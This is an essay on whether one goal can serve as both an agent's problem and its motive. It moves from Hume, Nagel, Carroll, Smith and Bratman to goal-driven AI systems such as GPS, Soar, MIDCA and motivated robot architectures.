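# Can a goal be both the problem an agent solves and its motive for solving it?

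## What a goal, a problem and a motive are, and why joining them looks circular

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent organises its behaviour to bring about. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers tend to use goals both to define a problem, because the state does not yet hold, and to explain why the agent tries to solve it. Suppose a woman comes home late and realises that her keys are on the kitchen table, behind a locked door. Her goal of being inside gives her a problem, because she does not know how to get past the door. If a passer-by asks why she is throwing gravel at a neighbour's window, she will probably cite the same goal and say that she wants to get in.

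Most people would accept that answer, but her wish to be inside is also what made the locked door a problem, and a philosopher may wonder how the same wish can explain why she works on it. Engineers who build artificial agents face a more practical version of the question. They can put a description of a goal into a program without including anything that makes the program pursue it. They can also add a timer or a reward signal, or use one of those instead of the description. Whether a goal alone would make such an agent act depends on what kind of thing a goal is.

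### Goals, problems and motives

Some goals serve others. The woman wants her neighbour awake only because he has a spare key, so waking him is an instrumental goal. If she wants warmth for its own sake, it is a final goal, often called a terminal goal in AI writing. In *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, Hobbs and Gordon wrote the link between ends and means as a rule of logic. If an agent wants E and believes that M would cause E, then wanting E causes the agent to want M. For example, wanting a light on causes a person to want to flip the switch if they believe that flipping it would turn on the light. Hobbs and Gordon admit that the rule has exceptions, since there are usually several ways to bring about E and the rule does not determine which one the agent will pick. The rule also applies only if the agent already wants something.

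A problem is a gap between the present state and a goal that the agent does not yet know how to close. This definition follows the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker. *Problem Solving As a Sufficient Condition of the Creative Process*, which quotes Duncker, distinguishes problems from tasks, where the person already knows the steps. Subtracting 14 from 239 is a task for most adults. For a preschooler who cannot subtract multi-digit numbers, it is a problem, and probably one the child cannot solve.

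Duncker's creature "has" a goal. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon use a stronger verb in *Human Problem Solving* (1972), where a person with a problem wants something and cannot see straight away which actions would get it. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses a still stronger one, defining a person with a problem as someone who intends to achieve a goal and finds no obvious path to it. On both of the later definitions, anyone who has a problem already has something very like a motive for solving it.

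The theory that Newell and Simon built on their definition leaves out the wanting. In that theory, as Ohlsson (2012) describes it in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, people solve problems by searching a "problem space", which consists of a mental representation of the problem, the goal, and the actions the solver will consider. A solution is a sequence of actions that ends at the goal. The theory can explain how a person reaches a solution once she is looking for one, but not why she is looking, because the definition already assumes that she wants the goal.

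*Towards an overarching model for electronic medical-record systems* describes two schools of medical record-keeping that order goals and problems in opposite ways. One school begins with a clinical problem and treats the goal as part of its solution. The other begins with what the patient wants and treats a problem as an obstacle to it. The paper reports that the difference confused even its own team. On the definitions above, an abnormal blood test is a problem only for somebody who already has the patient's health as a goal, although the doctor who finds it may well say that the problem came first.

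Wendt (2018), in *Is There a Problem in the Laboratory?*, makes a related criticism of experimental psychology. Researchers give their subjects a puzzle with instructions and assume that the subjects now have a problem. Wendt thinks they have a task instead, meaning something another person has set them. When he plays chess with his niece, he can see that her position is a problem for her, though it isn't one for him. He takes from the early phenomenologist Alexander Pfänder the view that a thing becomes a goal when somebody strives for it, whatever goal-like features it may have on paper. If he is right, a goal written in the instructions isn't a participant's goal until the participant strives for it. Wendt argues from descriptions of experience rather than measurements, and he concedes that laboratories sometimes do create real problems for participants, such as those who sweated and stuttered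 in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments.

A motive is whatever explains why an agent works on a problem rather than leaving it alone. This definition deliberately leaves open what kind of thing a motive is. Wendt quotes a less cautious definition, from work on task instructions, in which motives are "valued goals" that guide how long people attend to a problem and in what direction. If motives are goals, treating a goal as both the problem and the motive soon looks circular.

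### The puzzle

The trouble can take the form of an argument.

1. An agent that works on a problem, when it could leave the problem alone, has a motive for working on it.
2. The agent has the problem only because it has some goal, G.
3. The agent's motive is itself a goal, so it is either some other goal, H, or G again.
4. If the motive is H, then pursuing H is also something the agent does and could leave alone. H needs a motive too, and so does whatever goal supplies that motive, without end.
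5. If the motive is G, then the agent works towards G because G is what it is working towards.
6. So the search for a motive either never finishes or finishes by repeating what it set out to explain.

A few steps along the chain from G to H are harmless. The woman wants to get in because she is cold, or because she left the stove on, and either reason would satisfy the passer-by. The regress causes trouble only if every goal must get its motive from a further goal.

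"She is trying to get in because her goal is to get in" can sound like mere repetition, especially to someone who has just defined a goal as a state that an agent organises its behaviour to bring about. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in a scene where examiners applaud a candidate for a medical degree for saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power of putting people to sleep.

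The argument depends on two assumptions that look weak, namely that every goal needs a motive of the same kind and that a motive has to be a goal.

### Desires that have causes and no motives

David Hume thought the regress stopped quickly. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, the man can give no reason, and Hume thinks he needs none. Hume argues that something must be desirable on its own account, because one thing cannot always be wanted for the sake of another.

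In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel distinguishes motivated desires from unmotivated ones. A person arrives at a motivated desire by deliberating, as someone who finds the refrigerator empty comes to want to go shopping. An unmotivated desire, such as hunger, simply comes over a person. It still has an explanation, since going without food causes hunger. But going without food is not the person's reason for being hungry, because she didn't adopt hunger in order to get something else. The regress depends on the assumption that a goal without a further motive has no explanation, and Nagel's distinction removes that assumption.

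The reply stops the regress, but it can stop it too early, since anyone tired of answering "why?" can call the last thing mentioned an unmotivated desire. Someone could claim, for example, that the woman simply wants gravel to hit glass. A fair test of such claims is to take away the supposed further goal and see whether the desire remains. If the neighbour opens the front door and she drops the gravel, she wanted it to hit the window only as a means. Hunger roughly passes the test, because people still want food when they hope to get nothing else by eating.

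If reasons end at final goals, as Hume held, then the only reasons that can count against a final goal come from other goals. This view is called instrumentalism. Fehige, in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. It is closely related to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

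None of this answers the charge of repetition. Even if a man eats because he is hungry and there is no further reason, someone can still ask what his hunger adds to the fact that he goes for the food.

### Why more premises never produce a step

A tempting way to answer is to add something to the man's stock of beliefs. He is hungry, there is bread in the kitchen, and (here is the addition) he accepts that hungry people should eat the bread they have. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue of three pages from 1895, shows why this fails. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid:

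(A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.

(B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third thing.

He declines to accept the conclusion:

(Z) Those two sides are equal to one another.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant a further premise, (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and has Achilles write it in a notebook, but still declines to accept Z. Achilles then needs (D), that if A and B and C are true then Z must be true. Months later the notebook holds over a thousand premises, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, their introduction to the piece, note that it drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime. Philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

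Achilles' mistake was to add C as a premise. A and B already entail Z, so C doesn't make the argument any stronger. The Tortoise lacks the habit of moving from premises to a conclusion, and another premise can't supply that habit. Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, attributes this reading to Gilbert Ryle, who held that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something, which differs from knowing one more truth.

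The woman on the doorstep can likewise accept that she wants to be inside, that waking the neighbour would get her inside, and even that people in her position should wake their neighbours, and still stay sitting on the step. Her case is if anything worse than the Tortoise's, because Z was a sentence that could be written in the notebook, and throwing gravel is an action. G. E. M. Anscombe complained in *Intention* (1957) that philosophers miss this. According to Small's *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (2022), her target was the common picture of practical reasoning as ordinary reasoning that happens to end in "I ought to do such-and-such", which is one more thing to believe.

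Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, extends Carroll's point to minds in general, including ones people might build. He uses the invented word "fuzzle" for whatever a mind takes to be the thing to do. A mind may believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle and that a toddler is on the tracks, yet do nothing. To act, it also needs a "dynamic", a process that takes whatever the mind has labelled fuzzle and sends it to the system that controls movement. Believing that it would be fuzzle to have such a process does not help a mind that lacks one, just as arguing with a rock does not make it act.

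One reader objected that the regress starts again, because a second dynamic would be needed to make the first one run, and a third to make the second run. The reply, which seems right, was that dynamics act rather than state anything. The Tortoise could keep going because each new rule went into the notebook as a sentence, which does nothing until somebody applies it, while a running process is already doing something. Another commenter's objection is harder to answer. Having to start somewhere does not mean that one has started in the right place, and a dynamic that sends everything labelled fuzzle to the muscles will do so whatever the label is on.

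Hobbs and Gordon's logic also includes the step from wanting to doing, as a causal clause. On their definition, a person tries to reach a goal when having some means to it as a subgoal causes her to carry out that means. If Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to a shop where Chris happens to be buying groceries, but the wish to meet played no part in causing the drive, Pat has not tried to meet Chris. The logic can state that wanting causes doing, but in a real agent something has to make that happen.

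### The motive as a state

"The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987), by Michael Smith, offers a candidate for that something. Smith's account depends on the idea of direction of fit, which philosophers usually trace to a story of Anscombe's. A man goes round a shop with a list of things to buy, and a detective follows him, writing down what he takes. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man comes out with margarine. The shopper bought the wrong thing, whereas the detective wrote down the wrong thing and can't correct that by sending the man back for butter. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to fit the world, while desires are like the shopper's because the person who has them tries to make the world fit them.

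Smith explains the metaphor "supposed to fit" in terms of dispositions, meaning what a person tends to do under given conditions. When someone perceives that *p* is false, a belief that *p* tends to go away, while a desire that *p* tends to stay and disposes the person to bring *p* about. Smith then argues that having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal, that having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit, and that being in such a state is having a desire.

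This is an explicit argument that the goal and the motive coincide, and it also shows where the charge of repetition goes wrong. The word "goal" can mean what the woman wants, which is to be inside, or her wanting it. What she wants sets the problem, which is the gap between being on the doorstep and being inside. Her wanting it is a state that moves her, and it can do so without her consulting it or adding it to her premises.

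Smith's answer resembles Molière's to some extent, because "She is disposed to do what she thinks will get her in" does not reveal much about what goes on in her head. But it excludes other explanations, such as that she was a burglar checking whether anyone was at home, or that she had bet a friend she could hit the window. We can also predict from it that she will stop once the door opens and ring a locksmith if the neighbour turns out to be away. The opium answer excludes far less, since nobody had doubted that the opium was what put the patients to sleep.

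David Sobel and David Copp argued in 2001 that the dispositions do not properly separate beliefs from desires. Some beliefs persist despite plain evidence against them, and some desires fade as soon as a person sees they won't be fulfilled. Smith's phrase "tends to" allows for a few such cases, but the more exceptions it allows, the less the definition rules out.

Warren Quinn raised a deeper objection. He imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man does not want music or news, and he does not fear silence. He is just in a state that disposes him to turn radios on. Smith's definition seems to count this state as a desire, yet Quinn found it hard to see how it could make turning on a radio sensible, even from the man's own point of view. This is a good objection to the view that desires justify what people do, but a weaker one if a motive is only whatever explains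 why an agent works on something rather than leaving it alone. Quinn's man has a motive in that sense, even though it is pointless.

Dispositions leave another gap, because something can have a disposition without exercising it yet. Salt is soluble even while it sits in the jar. Similarly, a woman can be disposed to wake her neighbour but first spend half an hour on the step, hoping that somebody else will come home.

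### Intentions that pose problems

Michael Bratman thinks a further state, intention, is needed between wanting and acting. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he calls desires merely potential influences on conduct. A person may want both to go to the cinema and to stay at home on the same evening, and neither desire settles what she will do. An intention to go does settle it. She will then go when the time comes unless she reconsiders or something stops her, and she resists reconsidering without good cause. Bratman therefore calls intentions conduct-controlling.

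Intentions also shape a person's thinking before the time to act. A man who decides on Monday to visit his mother on Saturday now has to work out how to get there. If he doesn't settle this in time, his plans will be incoherent, so the intention pushes him to look for means. Once he has decided to drive, he can no longer agree to lend his sister the car that day. In Bratman's terms, intentions pose problems for further deliberation and filter the options that a person admits as solutions.

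So a single state both controls conduct and sets problems, the two jobs that seemed to conflict. This isn't circular, because making up his mind both gave the man a problem about Saturday and led him to work on it, and neither effect has to explain the other. The account also distinguishes between two women who are each standing on a doorstep and want to be inside. One has decided to wait for her flatmate, and the other has decided to get in now. Only the second needs to find a way past the door. This fits well with the 2025 definition of a problem in terms of what an agent intends.

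If intending to do something gave a person a new reason to do it, people could make any foolish project reasonable just by deciding on it. Bratman answers this "bootstrapping" worry by saying that intentions shape the reasoning that follows without adding a reason for the intended act. The man should look up the route because he is going, but his decision to go does not make the visit a better idea.

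Bratman's account requires an agent that can hold a commitment over time and notice when its plans don't fit together. Adults can do that, but it is not obvious who or what else can. The account also does not explain why the man decided to see his mother. Bratman explains decisions like that by what people want and believe.

### Whether reason can move anyone by itself

If intentions come from desires and beliefs, are the desires necessary? Hume argues in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that they are, because reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will. Reason, on his account, traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he must pay, and the sums direct him once he cares about the debt. Hume argues that discovering a causal connection likewise won't move a person who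 cares about neither the cause nor the effect.

Nagel argues against this, starting from prudence. Suppose a man orders firewood in July for January. He is not cold and has no present craving for warmth, but he expects to be cold, and that seems to be enough to motivate him. A follower of Hume will insist that he must have a present desire, perhaps a general wish that his future needs be met. Nagel allows that we can credit the man with such a desire, but thinks this proves little. Whenever someone deliberately pursues a goal, we can correctly say that he wants it. But he may want it because he sees a reason to pursue it, in which case the desire did not give him the reason.

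He supports this with a comparison to logic that recalls Carroll. We can credit someone who reasons correctly with a belief in the laws of logic, but that person doesn't use the belief as a premise.

Nagel then argues that if only present desires could give reasons, a man who in July has no desire about January would have no reason to prepare for a winter he fully expects. He might also want something in July for January that he knows he will not want when January comes. He would then have a reason to prepare for something he knows he will have no reason to do. Nagel finds this absurd, and concludes that a person who understands that his future is as real as his present can be moved by that understanding.

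Hume's reply was that some passions, including a general appetite for what is good, are calm, and people mistake them for reason because they cause so little disturbance. The man ordering firewood could be acting on one of these. It is hard to think of an observation that would show whether he is moved by a calm passion or a recognised reason, since he would order the wood either way.

Smith's position suggests that the dispute matters less than it seems to. He can grant Nagel that a belief might produce a desire, but he would still insist that when the man picks up the telephone to order wood, he is in a state that disposes him to make the world fit it, and that this state is a desire whatever produced it. Nagel and Hume disagree about where the state comes from. On Smith's account, a person who saw every reason to prepare for winter but lacked that desire would not order the wood, a kind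 of inaction most people have seen in others or themselves.

### Energy and direction

Arguments about motives often conflate the question of what makes an agent act at all with the question of what makes it do one thing rather than another. Psychologists distinguish these as energy and direction, which Donald Hebb compared to an engine and a steering gear.

What starts a person acting can differ from what directs the action, even in the case of the woman on the doorstep. The cold gets her to her feet, but by itself it could equally set her walking round the block. Her goal of being inside and her belief about the spare key direct her to the gravel and the neighbour's window. On a mild night, with the same goal and belief, she might sit on the step until morning. Smith would probably object that the cold works by strengthening her desire to be warm, so that a single state both moves and directs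 her. He may be right about people, who get cold and want warmth as part of the same condition, but the same doesn't follow for an agent whose builders install what starts it separately from what steers it.

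## A program that is given its goal

The General Problem Solver (GPS) is an agent of that kind. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon presented it at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the following month. A person gives GPS a goal and starts it, and the program works out what else it must achieve to reach it. Newell, Shaw and Simon meant GPS as a theory of human thinking as well as a working program. They had asked college sophomores to think aloud while solving exercises in symbolic logic, and they designed GPS to reproduce what the students said and wrote.

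Their paper defines a problem by what a solver "desires". No part of GPS is called a desire, so either a part with another name functions as one or the program works without one.

### Differences, operators and subgoals

GPS deals with objects and operators. An object might be a chess position or a formula, and an operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. To set a problem, a person describes the starting object, the desired object, and the operators GPS may use. The person also supplies a table of which operators affect which differences between objects, and a ranking of those differences by how hard they are to remove.

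The program recognises three types of goal:

1. Transform object *a* into object *b*.
2. Apply operator *q* to object *a*.
3. Reduce the difference *d* between *a* and *b*.

To transform *a* into *b*, GPS compares them, picks the most important difference and sets up the subgoal of reducing it. It then looks in the table for an operator that affects this difference, and sets up the subgoal of applying that operator. If the operator doesn't fit the object as it stands, GPS sets up another subgoal, to transform the object into something the operator does fit, and goes through the same steps for that. Whenever an operator succeeds, it produces a new object, which GPS compares with *b*. Newell, Shaw and Simon call this means-ends analysis.

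In the logic example, GPS has to turn R · (−P ⊃ Q), which reads "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q ∨ P) · R, which reads "Q or P, and R". The most important difference is that R comes first in one formula and last in the other. GPS applies a rule that turns A · B into B · A and gets (−P ⊃ Q) · R. The bracketed parts still have different connectives, ⊃ and ∨, so GPS applies another rule, which turns A ⊃ B into −A ∨ B. Two negations cancel, so the result is (P ∨ Q) · R. P and Q are still in the wrong order, so GPS swaps them, finds no remaining difference, and stops.

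A short control loop runs all this, starting from a box labeled "Command to achieve goal". GPS first checks whether the goal is worth achieving and whether success looks likely. If the goal passes, GPS selects a method and executes it, and if the method fails, it repeats the loop. For a subgoal, "worth achieving" has a fairly definite meaning. GPS makes progress by replacing a goal with easier ones, so a subgoal that is no easier than the goal above it isn't worth pursuing. GPS can't make this comparison for the top goal, because there is no goal above it.

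### The child who has to get to nursery school

Newell, Shaw and Simon also explain means-ends analysis with an everyday example, in which a parent wants to take their son to nursery school but the car won't start.

| What the parent wants | What stands in the way | What would deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| The boy at nursery school | Distance | The car |
| A car that runs | A dead battery | A new battery |
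| A new battery | The parent hasn't got one | A repair shop |
| The shop to fit the battery | The shop doesn't know about the car | A telephone |

The example ends at the telephone with "And so on". In each row, something the parent lacks becomes a smaller task.

The parent wants the shop to fit a battery only because the parent wants to get the boy to school. If the school closes for the day, the parent can forget about the battery until at least the next day. No row of the table produces the wish to get the boy to school, which the analysis takes as given from the start. A parent who hoped to spend the morning at home could learn the same facts about the car and be pleased.

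In GPS, a typed command takes the place of the parent's wish. All the subgoals follow from that command, the table of operators and the loop.

### Whether the loop is a motive

If a motive is whatever explains why an agent works on a problem rather than leaving it alone, the control loop is a good candidate. Suppose an operator halts GPS halfway through the logic exercise. The description of the target formula stays in memory, but work stops until the operator restarts the loop. In Hebb's comparison, the loop is the engine and the description is the steering gear. The same loop will prove theorems or rearrange trigonometric identities, depending only on the description of the goal.

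What GPS does next depends on how far it still is from the goal. If one rule doesn't apply, it tries another, and if the gap closes early, it stops early. A sceptic can call this mere execution, since a payroll program also keeps going until it has finished and nobody credits it with a motive. But the payroll program goes through its steps in a fixed order, whether or not the last one worked. A running copy of GPS has roughly the kind of state that Michael Smith's account of desire describes, one that persists while the world fails to match it and disposes the agent to make the world match. For GPS, that world consists of a few lines of logic.

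The greater difficulty is that GPS has nothing else to do. It can reject a subgoal or run out of methods, but it can't set the problem aside for something better. The regress in the previous section began with an agent that works on a problem it could leave alone, and GPS barely fits that description. It works on a particular problem because somebody entered it, and on any problem at all because somebody started the program.

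Marvin Minsky took GPS as a model for goals in general. In *Difference-Engines*, a chapter of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asks what process in a machine could give the impression of having a goal, and sets three conditions. The machine must contain a description of a "desired" situation. It must have subagents (small processes) that are aroused by differences between the desired and the actual situation. And each subagent must act in a way that tends to shrink the difference that aroused it. Minsky holds that ambition and disappointment come from the many processes that get involved when a person pursues a goal, and are not part of the goal itself.

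GPS has a central loop that looks for differences, whereas in Minsky's version, the difference-engine, the difference itself activates a subagent. The gap between the actual and desired situations is the problem, and it also starts the work on it. That is about as close as a machine could come to having one thing be both problem and motive. But even a thermostat does this. It has a description of a desired temperature and a switch that closes when the room is colder than that, and the heating it turns on reduces the difference. Minsky might have accepted this, since he wrote only of giving the impression of having a goal.

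Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, show how little an impression of a goal can amount to. Their program starts with no notion of having goals. It observes its own actions, for instance moving blocks about, and learns that it could describe them as if it were striving for a certain arrangement. They point out, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that such a description can be useful even when goals don't determine what the system does. In some designs the learned goal serves only to interpret what happens. Erasing it from a program like that would leave the blocks moving as before. Erasing the target formula from GPS would leave the loop with nothing to compare, so in GPS the goal does more than describe. (Botelho and his co-authors also describe designs that go on to change their behaviour because of the goals they have learned.)

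Robin Hill, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University of Wyoming, doubts that any of this amounts to wanting. In a blog post for Communications of the ACM, she argues against people who predict that a superintelligent computer will want things. In her view, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does not want to win, and anything in its behaviour that looks like will expresses the will of people who came before it.

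Her argument uses the Turing machine, a mathematical model that covers everything an ordinary computer can compute. The machine has a set of symbols, a set of states, and a table that fixes what it does next for every pairing of state and symbol. A programmer can easily define an expression like Wants(A, P) and write it on the machine's tape. Hill asks what could produce a goal that nobody had assumed beforehand. If the source is on the tape, somebody put it there. If it is a state or a table entry, we still need to know how it got into the design. A random change to one bit would produce something new, but nobody would call that deliberate. Finally, she considers a running process, since fulfilling a desire means changing the world, which takes execution. But a running process isn't a Turing machine, because a Turing machine is only a definition.

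Hill is surely right that GPS contains no source for its top goal, but finding that a goal came from outside an agent doesn't settle whether the agent now has it. Evolution wired hunger into a newborn baby's nervous system, and the baby is still hungry. Nagel would call its hunger an unmotivated desire.

Hill's last possibility, that volition is a process, also deserves more attention than she gives it. A printout of GPS does nothing, like the premises in Achilles' notebook, while a running copy works on the formula it was started with. If volition is a process, it can't be found in a definition, and its absence there doesn't show that the running machine lacks it. Hill could still say that reducing a difference isn't wanting in the full sense, because "wanting" suggests that something matters to the machine. Nothing about GPS gives much reason to think that anything does, but the definition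 of a motive doesn't require it.

### Soar and the problem of being stuck

Newell soon became dissatisfied with GPS. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he came to concentrate on the inflexibility of his early programs and spent the last decade of his life on a successor, Soar. He developed it with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and they described it in "SOAR: An Architecture for General Intelligence" (1987).

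In GPS, the three methods specify which subgoals to create. Soar creates a subgoal when it gets stuck. It works in cycles, and in each one, all the rules that match the current situation fire and propose operators, along with preferences among them. If the preferences single out one operator, Soar selects it and carries it out. If they don't, Soar has reached an impasse.

Suppose a Soar program has to get the boy to nursery school. Its rules propose ringing a taxi and ringing the repair shop, and no rule prefers either. This is a tie, one kind of impasse, and Soar sets up a subgoal to break it. Within the subgoal it can use other knowledge, for example to work out how long each option would take. If it learns that the taxi would come sooner, it prefers the taxi, which breaks the tie, and Soar discards the subgoal. It then stores a new rule summarising what it worked out, so that the same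 choice won't stop it next time. An impasse can also arise when no rule proposes anything, when the preferences contradict each other, or when Soar has selected an operator but has no rule for carrying it out.

By the definition Newell and Simon made standard, a problem requires an agent that doesn't know how to get what it wants. An impasse in Soar is that lack of knowledge. The impasse both creates a subgoal and starts the work on it, with no separate step for deciding whether to pursue the subgoal. So a subgoal in Soar is a problem, and solving it requires no motive beyond the way the architecture runs.

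The top goal can't arise this way, because a program can only get stuck while doing something. Soar begins with a top state that no impasse produced, and a programmer's rules give it a task there. Without such rules, Soar finds no operator in the top state and sets up a subgoal to find one. It has no rules that apply there either, so it reaches another impasse and sets up a subgoal under that. Subgoals accumulate until they reach a limit that the designers included partly to catch such loops. Programmers usually avoid this by giving an idle agent an operator that only waits.

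The empty Soar resembles the regress of motives, except that it runs downwards. Each subgoal exists to find something to do in the state above it, but none ever finds anything. The architecture has the energy to keep working, but it has no direction until somebody writes it a task.

### What makes a situation a problem

GPS and Soar both take their top goal from a person and treat the distance to it as the problem. Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, objects that a starting state and a goal state are not enough to make a problem. AI researchers commonly write a problem as

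P = (Σ, s₀, g)

where s₀ is the initial state, g is the goal, and Σ is a model of the possible states, the available actions and the results of those actions. Cox complains that nothing in this formula records what is wrong with s₀ or why anyone should prefer g. The researcher knows, and the program has to carry on without that information. Cox calls such exercises puzzles, which is close to what Wendt meant by calling them tasks.

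He illustrates the point with toy blocks. In one exercise, a program must put block A on block B for no reason. In another, blocks A, B and C form a house, and the program must put a triangular block D on top to keep out the rain. The formula represents both exercises in the same way. Yet if D went missing, a program with a record of the rain could look for another cover, while one with only the instruction "D on A" could only look for D.

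Cox proposes to define a problem as a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions. One of his examples is a homeowner whose neighbours let their lawns grow and abandon vehicles in the street. This lowers the value of her house, and Cox thinks she has a problem even if she doesn't want to sell at present. The example is a difficulty for goal-based definitions of a problem, because the neighbours' neglect doesn't prevent anything she is now trying to do. A defender of such a definition would have to say that she has a standing wish to be able to sell one day, which seems plausible for most owners. But if an owner is certain never to sell or borrow against the house, it is hard to see the fall in value as a problem on either definition, so Cox's account may depend on goals more than it appears to.

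He tries out the idea with MIDCA, a program that controls a simulated underwater vehicle. MIDCA has orders to clear mines from two areas of a harbour. On the way to one of them, the vehicle detects an unexpected mine. The mine lies outside the shipping lane, so MIDCA adds a goal of avoiding it and carries on. Later the vehicle detects another unexpected mine, this time inside the lane, so MIDCA adds a goal of clearing it and changes its plan.

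Nobody had given MIDCA the goal of clearing that particular mine, and GPS could not have added it because GPS had to be given its goals. But MIDCA could treat the two mines differently only because its designers had supplied the knowledge that a mine in the lane endangers friendly ships, and had made such danger a reason to add a goal. MIDCA therefore got its motive partly from background knowledge, whereas GPS got its motive from a command. Cox presents recognising problems independently as a challenge to the field and does not claim to have solved it.

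### Programs that choose among goals

If MIDCA can create a goal from what it knows about ships, a program might also be able to create or choose its top-level goals, given some basis for choosing them. Simon made an early attempt at this in "Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition" (1967), a reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had complained in 1963 that human thinking serves many motives at once, while a computer program pursues only one.

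Simon started from the assumption that a mind can attend to only one or very few things at a time. An agent with several needs must therefore address them in some order and have a way of stopping. In his account, it may stop working on a goal when it has reached the goal or come near enough, used up its time, or failed too often. It must also be open to interruption. While a parent is on the telephone to a repair shop, for example, some part of the mind must keep monitoring for smoke, noises and signs of hunger. If one of these is urgent enough, it interrupts the call. Simon connected emotion with such interruptions.

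Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, quote Simon's definition of motivation as "that which controls attention at any given time". On this definition, GPS hardly needs motivation, because nothing competes for its attention. An agent with Simon's mechanism can leave a problem alone, so it makes sense to ask why it hasn't. The answer includes the agent's needs and how urgent they are, but Simon's theory takes those needs as given.

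Philippe Morignot and Barbara Hayes-Roth put a similar idea into a robot. Morignot and Hayes-Roth, in *Why does an Agent Act* (1995), took five motivations from the psychologist Abraham Maslow and translated them for a machine. Physiological need became the level of the battery, and safety meant avoiding stairways and hostile agents. Affiliation meant achieving other agents' goals, achievement meant finishing the robot's own jobs, and learning meant covering unknown areas. Each motivation has a weight *w*, which the designer or the robot can set, and a strength *s*, which changes with circumstances. Each step that the robot's reasoning might take next has a relevance *r* to each motivation. The control program rates a step by adding up the products over the five motivations,

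rating = Σ *w* × *s* × *r*

and takes the step with the highest rating.

In an invented example, physiology has a weight of 3, learning has a weight of 1, and every relevance is 1 or 0. When the battery is nearly full, the physiological strength is 0.1 and the strength of learning is 0.8. Planning to recharge rates 0.3 and planning to explore 0.8, so the robot explores. When the battery runs down and the physiological strength reaches 0.6, recharging rates 1.8, so the robot recharges. If a designer swapped the two weights, recharging would rate 0.6 and exploring 2.4, and the robot would keep exploring with a failing battery. Morignot and Hayes-Roth compare a profile like this to a starving artist.

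The program's motivations can create goals as well as rank them. If a need passes a threshold and no current goal would satisfy it, the program generates a goal that would. In the researchers' early trials, a mobile robot that nobody had spoken to for a long time went to recharge its batteries. In another scenario, people asked it to deliver a book and then to make copies of a paper. Partway through, its physiological need crossed the threshold, and it went to the nearest socket before returning to its errands. These trials showed that the design worked but did not measure how well, which the two researchers left for later. They write that the robot always does the right thing "from its point of view", but that would be true whatever weights anyone chose, so it gives little reason to favor the design.

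Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno define an agent as an object that serves a goal, so a table is an agent when somebody rests a computer on it. The table's goal comes from its user. If every user's goal came from someone else, the goals would have no source. Luck and d'Inverno introduce autonomous agents, which generate their own goals from motivations, and say they do so "to escape an infinite regress".

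In this scheme, a motivation isn't a goal. Greed can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank, and it is the reason for the robbery, but only the goal specifies a state of affairs to bring about. This answers one step of the regress argument, the claim that a motive must itself be a goal. If greed isn't a goal, nobody needs to ask which further goal it serves.

In Luck and d'Inverno's formal model, a motivation has a kind, a numerical strength, and a marker for whether that strength is fixed or can vary. Hunger, for instance, rises while the agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The agent also has a repository of known goals, from which it adopts the set that would do the most for its current motivations. Because it retrieves existing goals, "generate" overstates what it does. Luck and d'Inverno wrote the model in a specification language and did not test it on a running agent in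 that paper.

They also describe work by the philosopher Aaron Sloman that complicates the division into two levels. Sloman distinguished motives from subgoals, but he noticed that a subgoal sometimes "comes to be valued as an end" because the agent has lost the record of what it was for. A parent might keep collecting spare batteries for years after selling the car. In such an agent, a subgoal can become a top-level goal, so an observer can't tell from a goal's position at the top whether it started as a motive or a subgoal.

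### A robot on a desert island

A recent program of this type comes from Ursula Addison, a computer scientist at the City University of New York. *La VIDA* (Addison, 2026), a conference abstract of her 2025 journal article, describes an agent whose goals have become useless and which gets little guidance about what to pursue instead. An earlier workshop version, *la VIDA* (Addison, 2024), describes the design and a test.

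The agent in Addison's example is Alfred, a household robot that loses its family during a sea voyage and ends up on an island. Alfred is in working order and has a full battery, but there are no floors to vacuum. Addison gives Alfred an "identity profile" made up of roles such as housekeeper, scores for the five personality factors that many psychologists use, and scores for ten basic values. For instance, Alfred gets 0.9 out of 1 for conscientiousness, and on a scale from −1 to 1 it gets 1 for achievement and −1 for hedonism. A hand-written table converts roles into drives, so a housekeeper has the drive to maintain order. The program ranks the goals in a library by how well they suit this profile and how useful they are, and it adjusts later choices using a record of past successes and failures.

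Addison compared this program with a version that lacked the motivation system. She ran each one 100 times, in sessions of up to seven goals, and added up the utility of the goals achieved. A goal's utility is a score for how much it benefits the agent and its surroundings. The program with the motivation system had a higher total utility on average. She calls the results "far from conclusive" and suggests that the starting values might explain them.

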